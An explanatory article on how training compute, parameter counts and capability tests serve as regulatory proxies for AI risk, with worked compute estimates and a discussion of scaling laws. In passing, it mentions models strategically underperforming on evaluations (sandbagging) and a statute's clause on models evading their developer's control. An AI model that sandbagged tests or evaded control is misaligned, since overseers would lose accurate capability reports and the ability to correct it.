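# Training compute, model size and capability evaluations as proxies for AI risk

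## Risk, capability, training compute and what a proxy must do

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task, from summarising a document to writing software. Some of their abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that helps a company find security holes in its own software can also help a thief find them. Governments and AI developers therefore want to know how much harm a model might do, preferably before its release. They cannot measure this directly, because the harm lies in the future and depends partly on what users will do with the model. Instead, they can measure the computation used to train it, its size, and its scores on tests of particular abilities, and use these as proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for the harm it might do.

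Some laws already use such proxies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and California's law on frontier models (roughly, the most advanced general-purpose ones) sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025; NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference) finds three positions in the literature: some researchers favour computation thresholds if regulators implement them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some would accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk itself. They disagree partly about how closely computation tracks danger, and partly about what one can fairly expect of a proxy.

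### Risk and catastrophe

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. Severity can be measured in deaths, injuries or money, and likelihood is a probability, ideally over a stated period. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that might, by deploying a system, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. On this definition, a dangerous capability is not by itself a risk. If nobody with access to the model wants to misuse it, and it causes no harm on its own, the likelihood of harm stays near zero however capable the model is.

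A risk is global when the harm would cross borders or reach catastrophic scale. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen would do both, while malicious code can cross borders without being catastrophic, doing modest damage in each of many countries. The category has no sharp boundary. Writers use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for events that could seriously damage human well-being across the world, and reserve "existential risk" for events that could end humanity or permanently and severely limit its prospects.

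A statute needs something firmer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above one billion dollars. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does any of these things:

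- gives expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages, with no meaningful human oversight, in conduct that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

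The definition sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood, so "foreseeable and material" remains a matter of judgement. Fifty deaths is also far below what most people mean by a global catastrophe, and the single-incident condition seems to exclude a billion dollars lost through many small frauds. Because of the exclusion for public information, the definition counts only what the model adds to what a library or search engine already offers. Finally, the statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This makes the compute proxy part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so a model trained with less compute cannot pose such a risk in the statutory sense, whatever it can do.

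### How developers train and run a model

The models discussed here are neural networks, which contain a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes which token is likely to come next.

Training sets the model's parameters in two main stages. In pre-training, which usually takes most of the computation, developers run enormous amounts of text or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal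 strengthens the tendencies behind the desirable ones, such as a correct proof or a program that works. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference.

All of this work is arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single elementary step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed, and the two terms are easy to confuse in print. Heim and Koessler (2024) work through an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training at the time, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s for the type of arithmetic they consider. Running for a week (604,800 seconds), one such chip carries out about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, the 10²⁶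 operations in the California statute would take some 530,000 chips a week, or 10,000 chips about a year. In practice it would take somewhat longer, since chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

### From compute to risk

An argument from any of these measurements to a judgement about danger has to travel along a chain:

training compute and size → capability → uplift or harmful behaviour → harm → risk

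More compute lets a developer train a larger network on more data, which lowers the loss. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and capability can lead to harm in two ways. A person may use the model to do something harmful better than they could by other available means, and this improvement is called uplift. The model may also do something harmful that nobody asked for, and its propensity is how often it does so. The weapons clause in SB 53 describes uplift, and the clause on evading control describes harmful behaviour by the model. Whether either leads to harm also depends on outside conditions, since an attack can fail because the attacker lacks materials or the defenders are prepared. The final step, from harm to risk, differs from the others because risk is an estimate over all the harms that might occur, each weighted by its likelihood.

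Errors can enter at every step between training compute and risk. Heim and Koessler point out that models got worse at some tasks as they grew, though on some of these tasks performance improved again with further growth. They also note that a model's abilities can jump suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly. Better methods let later developers reach the same capability with less compute. Bengio and colleagues add that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone. A count of pre-training operations does not capture most of these effects.

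Harm also depends on the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, and on whether the same model helps defenders more than attackers. Whether greater capability increases harm overall is somewhat uncertain. People use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure can do more harm, but greater accuracy and robustness make some failures rarer. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought it was impossible to tell which effect was larger.

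Such errors add up along the chain, so a proxy further from risk is weaker evidence, even if each link is fairly strong by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are each 0.8, and that the errors at different links are independent. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk between models. Capability, which is only one link from risk, would account for 64%.

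Capability tests avoid the errors of inferring capability from training compute. They are still subject to errors in inferring risk from capability, and they add measurement error, since a test score only estimates capability. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

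### What a proxy must do

A proxy should be closely related to the risk it stands for, but if that were the only requirement, there would be little reason to use training compute. For practical reasons, a regulator also needs a quantity that people can measure cheaply and early, that outsiders can check, and that a developer cannot easily change without also changing the risk.

The timing of a proxy matters because some precautions are useless if taken late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the request of the state's governor, gives the example of rules on how developers handle training data. A developer can hardly follow them if it learns only after release that its model is covered. Training compute is known in advance because developers estimate it to plan their budgets. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and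 usage figures only once it has users.

Outside checking matters because a developer who alone decides whether a rule applies may decide that it does not. The same report cites an earlier New York AI law that left this decision to the regulated firms and met with widespread "null compliance".

The last requirement is that a proxy be hard to evade. A developer who keeps the same methods can stay under a compute threshold only by training a less capable model, which is roughly what the rule intends. Model size is easier to manipulate. Developers can prune a network, removing parameters that contribute little, or build a mixture-of-experts model, which holds many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Both change the parameter count a good deal but may hardly change capability. Test scores are the easiest to manipulate, because a developer can choose convenient tests or train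 a model to do badly on them. A model might also underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging.

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics on tests of this sort. The table gives their ratings for compute, size and capability evaluations.

| Test | Training compute | Number of parameters | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Low to medium | Medium to high |
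| Ease of measurement | High | High | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders can verify it | High | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are first-pass judgements, not measurements, made in 2024 by two authors who favour compute as an initial filter. Some look too favourable to evaluations, since the authors themselves stress how hard it is to prove that a model lacks an ability and how much a small change in a question's wording can alter the result.

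Two of the ratings for compute are open to dispute. On outside checking, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* nearly reverses the order, because other parties can rerun an evaluation, whereas checking training compute may require someone to monitor the machines. Both positions are reasonable because they assume different outsiders. A company that rents out the chips can see how long they ran, and an independent laboratory with access to the model can repeat a test, but neither can easily carry out the other's check. On circumvention, *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques, set out by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a model with frontier capabilities below a training-compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model and using unusually large amounts of computation at inference. The high rating holds if the method stays fixed, but developers are free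 to change it.

These objections do not remove the trade-off between fidelity and cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places training compute, general benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations in rising order of both. A direct estimate of risk continues the pattern, as Heim and Koessler rate it high for correlation with risk and low for ease of measurement.

### Missed models and false alarms

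Any threshold on an imperfect proxy will misclassify some models. A false negative is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a false positive is a harmless model that falls above it. For a given proxy, a regulator who moves the threshold to reduce one kind of error will usually increase the other.

How much each kind of mistake matters depends on what happens to the models that are flagged and to those that are not. In another invented case, 5 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags about 54 models, of which 50 are harmless. Fifty false alarms are tolerable if a flag leads only to a report and a closer look, but they would be hard to defend if it led to a ban. Nobody looks again at the one dangerous model that the filter missed.

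Evaluations also understate risk in some cases and overstate it in others. Testers may pass a dangerous model because they failed to bring out an ability that a determined user later finds. They may also overestimate the risk from a model that answers written questions about pathogens very well but gives little help to someone who lacks the materials and cannot do the laboratory work.

Harmful and harmless uses of AI overlap in the compute they require. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that of ordinary academic and business projects. With the compute of a single academic experiment, an actor could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A compute threshold low enough to stop this would disrupt a great deal of legitimate work. The comparison does not establish that small models can cause a global catastrophe,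 because mass-produced content is far less dangerous than a weapon that kills thousands. It does show that lowering the threshold is not a general remedy for false negatives. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

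## Measuring training compute and model size

In their comparison, Heim and Koessler rate training compute highly for ease of measurement, and for an ordinary language model the calculation is short. Developers can count the operations from the model's design or from their chip usage. These methods draw on different records, so developers can use each to check the other. Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder, and two honest developers who decide differently may end up on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

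### Counting from the model's design

The design-based method multiplies three numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Almost all the computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. In the forward pass, from input to prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. These two operations per parameter add up to about 2N operations per token for a network with N parameters. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back through the layers from the error in the prediction. For each layer, it calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which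 it needs for the layer before, and how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which it needs to adjust them. Each calculation takes another two operations per parameter, so the backward pass requires about 4N operations per token. Together, the two passes require about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for training on D tokens.

Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The token count D is then about 10 trillion, and the training compute C is a little over 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

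The formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. These comparisons take more computation as the context, the stretch of text the model handles at once, gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws made the formula standard, showed that the omission is small if the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network, is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has a width of 16,384. At a context of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, the omitted computation adds about 4% to the formula's result. At 131,072 tokens it would add about two thirds. The European Commission states the same condition with the number of parameters in place of the width, apparently by mistake, and practically every language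 model meets that version.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold and well under half of California's.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

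C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it sustains during training. Chips run below their rated speed mainly because they spend time waiting for data or exchanging results with one another.

Meta's model card, the public data sheet for the Llama 3.1 models, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours of training for the 405B version. A GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour, in this case an NVIDIA H100, which is rated at 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have carried out 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion operations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Meta reported a utilisation of 38 to 43%, which reduces the total to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

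The result is 10 to 25% above the count from the design, which is good agreement for two methods that share almost no inputs. A total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean an average utilisation of about 35% over all the hours listed on the model card. The difference between the two estimates probably comes from post-training and from hours that added little or nothing to the pre-training count, such as restarts after hardware failures.

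Utilisation is the least reliable input for anyone without the developer's logs. The European Commission assumes 50% in both of its examples of the hardware method. For Llama 3.1 405B, this assumption would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45% more than the design-based count.

Chips also do some work that the formula omits. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. If they do this for the whole network, a hardware counter would show about 8ND operations, a third more than 6ND. The Commission excludes this recomputation, which seems right because it does not improve the model.

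### Why total size gives the wrong count

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The choice of N decides which side of the EU's threshold the model falls on:

- with active parameters, 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold;
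- with total parameters, 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

The hardware method shows that only the smaller figure is possible. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same rated speed for this kind of arithmetic. At the 16-bit rating, those hours allow at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's rated speed, but even the 8-bit ceiling of 1.9 × 10²⁵ is less than a third of the larger figure, 6.0 × 10²⁵. The smaller figure implies a plausible utilisation of 35% by the 16-bit rating, or 17% by the 8-bit one.

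The European Commission gives a version of the short formula that uses total parameters, but only for "some dense" large language models. For other designs, a developer must multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which depend on active parameters. Both models are from 2024 and are now well behind the frontier, but they make good examples because their developers published all the numbers.

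### What belongs in the count

There was no standard method for measuring training compute in 2024, when Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They did so partly because the known scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, were about pre-training. Fine-tuning also usually added only about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Measuring it was impractical because many companies may each fine-tune the same model many times. DeepSeek-V3's post-training was similarly small, at about 5,000 of 2.79 million total GPU-hours.

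The case for leaving out post-training is weaker now that developers get more of their gains from it, especially from reinforcement learning. Post-training compute is awkward to count because much of it goes to generating answers rather than training on them. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length to a problem, and its developer trains it on the best 10. Generation needs only forward passes, which take 2N operations per token, while training takes 6N. For each token of answer length, generating all 100 answers takes 200N operations and training on 10 of them takes 60N. A developer who counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total.

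The EU counts training compute broadly. Under a recital of the AI Act, it includes all activities meant to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission turned this into working rules in July 2025, which say that developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission treats particular kinds of computation. In the table, synthetic data is model-generated data, and distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model.

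| Computation | Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | No |
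| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Evaluations and other diagnostic tests | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The Commission's list of examples does not include reinforcement learning. The compute for its parameter updates clearly counts. The compute for generating the model's answers during training probably counts too, by analogy with private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for generating all 100. It is less clear whether the compute for scoring the answers counts, since the exclusion for auxiliary models covers only their training.

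For distillation, the rules count the compute a teacher model uses to write private text for a student towards the student's total, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, writes a trillion tokens of such text. This adds 2 × 10¹² × 10¹², or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to the student's total. If the teacher's training compute also counted, every student of this teacher would start above the threshold, however small and weak it was. But leaving it out means that the student's official figure covers only a small part of the computation behind its abilities.

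The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. This may leave a gap, since on a literal reading a developer could publish its own synthetic data and then exclude the compute used to generate it. Few developers would give away valuable data for this reason alone, but one whose model is just above the threshold might be tempted.

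The total also excludes abandoned experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. If the developer starts the new model from the parameters of an abandoned one, though, that earlier training counts. The official figure therefore covers the compute used for one model, which can be far less than the compute used for the research that led to it.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. This keeps the rule simple but makes the hardware method easy to get wrong. A chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers can perform twice as many operations in the same hours, so the developer must use the peak speed and the utilisation for the same number format. Rules also differ on integer (whole-number) arithmetic. The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, whereas California's statute covers "integer or floating-point operations",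 and Heim and Koessler would also count every type. Most training still uses floating-point numbers, so the difference has little effect for now.

The European Commission treats 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, it uses a second, narrower count that includes only operations that directly contribute to parameter updates, so the same model can have two correct figures for its training compute under the same guidelines.

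#### The permitted error

Developers should estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins and track the total afterwards. They may use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. When they notify the European Commission that a model reaches the threshold, they report the figure to two significant digits and describe their method.

The 30% margin matters mainly near the threshold, where a developer who estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵. It hardly matters for comparing models of different generations, because the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that pace 30% is a little over two months' growth.

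#### Modified models

If the original developer keeps training a model, even after its release, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. As a general guide, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the whole network on another 5.2 trillion tokens.

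If the second company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would lower the limit to about a quarter of its normal level.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use this much computation. Fine-tuning at 1% or 14% of pre-training compute falls well short of a third. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The one-third rule is easy to apply and spares small companies a great deal of paperwork, but it measures how much computation a change uses, and a change that uses little computation may still alter a model's abilities considerably.

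The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It has promised to review them as it gains experience, and it can change the threshold through a separate legal act. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

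### Estimating closed models from outside

Regulators mostly have to trust these figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and finds that none has an independent technical means of checking the compute a developer reports. For many leading models, no compute figure is public, so researchers have to estimate it.

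Outsiders usually estimate training compute from the hardware. A company may have announced how many chips are in a data centre, and news reports may suggest how long training lasted, which leaves utilisation to be guessed. Errors in these three figures multiply. Suppose that an outsider knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, the duration to within a factor of 2 and the utilisation to within a factor of 1.3. If all three errors are in the same direction, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 3.9. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is a factor of about 2.3, so an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would typically mean between 0.6 and 3.5 × 10²⁵. Such an estimate can show that a model used much more training compute than those of a few years earlier, but not whether it is above the EU's threshold.

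Published estimates have errors of this size or larger. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, grades its figures by confidence. Its "confident" figures may be off by a factor of about three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by about thirty.

Cloud companies could estimate training compute better than outside researchers by checking their own billing records. Ansari considers these records usable today, but says each company can see only its own machines. No single provider's records would show all the compute used by a developer that splits its training between providers or owns its chips. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. It did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

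Electricity use gives a cruder estimate. Meta's model card lists a power of 700 watts per chip, so 30.84 million GPU-hours correspond to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Someone who knew only the energy used could work backwards to an approximate number of operations, after allowing for cooling and idle machines. But they could not tell from power use alone whether the machines were training an AI or running, say, a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often this would cause false alarms.

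Outsiders can also estimate a closed model's size by questioning it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this with factual questions, on the theory that a model cannot work out isolated facts by reasoning and so must store them in its parameters. Among the open-weight models compared (those whose parameters anyone can download), a tenfold increase in size went with about 15 percentage points more correct answers, and size accounted for about 82% of the variation in scores. Despite this strong relationship, small differences in score change the estimate greatly. If a model scores 5 points higher than its size would predict, perhaps because its training data covered the questions well, the method overstates its size by a factor of about 2.2, or 4.7 if it scores 10 points higher.

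Training compute cannot be calculated from even an exact parameter count, because it also depends on the number of training tokens (D). Llama 3.1 405B processed about 39 tokens per parameter. Two of the European Commission's examples of small models processed far more: one with 3.8 billion parameters processed about 870 tokens per parameter, and one with 600 million parameters processed 60,000 per parameter.

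### What size does measure

Size is a good guide to the hardware needed to run a model. All the parameters normally have to be in memory, even those that are inactive for a given token, and at 16 bits each parameter takes two bytes. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. The computation needed depends instead on the active parameters, at about two operations per active parameter for each token.

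| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Memory for the parameters at 16 bits | 810 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Memory for the parameters at 4 bits | about 200 GB | about 340 GB |
| Operations per token when running | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

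DeepSeek-V3 needs more memory than Llama 3.1 405B but less than a tenth of the arithmetic, both to train and to run. A single parameter count therefore cannot reflect both how much memory a model needs and how much arithmetic it requires.

The amount of memory a model needs matters to regulators because it affects who can run an open-weight model without going through a company that monitors its use. A common type of server has eight H100 chips with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on this server at 16 bits per parameter, but it does at 8 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 GB at 4 bits, and an ordinary laptop can run it. Small size therefore increases some risks, because more people can use the model privately and remove its safeguards. A rule that exempts small models because they are considered weak also exempts the models that are hardest to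 track.

Model size is a much poorer guide to capability than training compute. Compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, and differences in data can easily outweigh differences in size. In the European Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP in training, nearly nine times as much as one with 3.8 billion parameters. Size also doesn't reflect the quality of the data or the training methods, both of which have improved quickly.

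Small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones on tests. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 identified the smallest model that scored above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because developers in 2024 knew the exam well and could choose training data that resembled it.

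In December 2024, less than five months after releasing Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. In Meta's own tests, the smaller model did better on competition mathematics problems (77.0% against 73.8%) and about as well on a programming test. It did worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that also relies on broad knowledge (68.9% against 73.3%). A parameter limit set between the two sizes would have separated models that were about equally good at mathematics and programming.

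### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to measure this trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as, in effect, its ability per parameter. To calculate it, they train reference models of different sizes and work out how test scores rise with size. They then find the size at which a reference model would match a given model's score, and divide this by the given model's actual size. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 4 billion has a density of 2.

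The "law" is that the density of the best models grows exponentially. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) fitted the trend to 29 open base models (models with pre-training only) and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses a doubling time of 3.5 months. At these rates, density grows 11 to 12 times in a year. If this growth held for every ability, developers could match a 405-billion-parameter model with one of about 33 to 38 billion parameters a year later, and with one of about 3 billion after two years.

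*Densing Law of LLMs* explains the trend with a simple scaling law, in which loss falls with size as N^−α. With better data, algorithms and architecture, developers can increase the exponent α and reach a lower loss with the same number of parameters. The paper predicts that the trend will last for a considerable time, and suggests that it may speed up if models begin to improve their own development. The fit itself doesn't support these predictions, because it describes a small number of models over a short period. A trend that divides the required size by more than ten every year must also slow down eventually.

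The fit also follows the densest models at each date, so it describes what the best developers can do rather than what a typical small model can do. It depends on the tests used to score the models too, because if developers optimise for popular benchmarks, density on those benchmarks will grow faster than general ability.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested the densing law on factual knowledge, using 100 open-weight models. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts as well, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year on its questions. The measured gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper says this falsifies the densing law, but that claim is too strong, because the paper accepts that density has risen on reasoning benchmarks. The result is better evidence that the law holds for some abilities and fails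 for others. The gap on the knowledge-heavy exam in the Llama comparison also supports this reading.

A parameter threshold would lose its meaning quickly for tasks that depend mainly on reasoning or writing code, and more slowly for tasks that depend on remembering obscure facts. This difference is less important to a regulator because a user can connect a small model to a search engine or a collection of documents, letting it look up much of what it could not store.

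## How capability rises with training compute

Training compute affects capability through the model's loss. Loss changes with compute regularly enough that developers can calculate it before they train a model. The relationship between loss and performance on particular tasks is less regular, and it matters more for judging danger.

### From compute to loss

Researchers derive scaling laws by training many fairly small models and fitting a curve to their losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the final losses with this formula:

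L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss L is the average, over tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training text. With exponents of about 0.3, a tenfold increase in size or data roughly halves the corresponding term and leaves E unchanged.

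The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, to test their findings. It has 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If a developer used ten times the compute and split the increase evenly, both N and D would grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times:

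L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended splitting additional compute evenly between model size and training data, because developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often exceed this ratio on purpose because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Compute therefore predicts loss consistently only among developers who divide it between size and data in similar ways.

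#### The corrected fit

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula.

| | Published fit, 2022 | Corrected fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
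| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The original team's fitting software stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit even worse. The early stop also produced overly narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked this from the same graph and found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. The advice to increase model size and data together still holds. The corrected formula supports it better than the published one, because it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale instead of about 70.

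With the corrected constants, ten times as much compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05, compared with 0.07 under the published constants. Both figures are extrapolations, because the largest model in the fitted data had 16 billion parameters.

### Why loss says little about a dangerous skill

A model with a loss of 1.97 gives the correct next token an average probability of about 14% (a geometric mean). At a loss of 1.92, the probability is about 15%. Nobody could tell from this change whether the model had learned to find security holes or to plan a laboratory procedure.

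One reason is that the loss averages over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to working attack code, and that the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. Its typical probability for the correct token would rise from 5% to 37%, but the overall loss would fall by only 0.000002, far too little to notice beside the 0.05 drop from a tenfold increase in compute. Losses are also comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, so a regulator cannot use them to compare developers.

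Models with similar losses can also differ widely in ability. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher, less than 0.03 above Chinchilla's, yet the two models' MMLU scores differed by more than 7 points.

### From loss to tasks

On many tests, scores rise fairly smoothly with compute once models can do the task at all. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, where random guessing scores 25%. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP hardly beat guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

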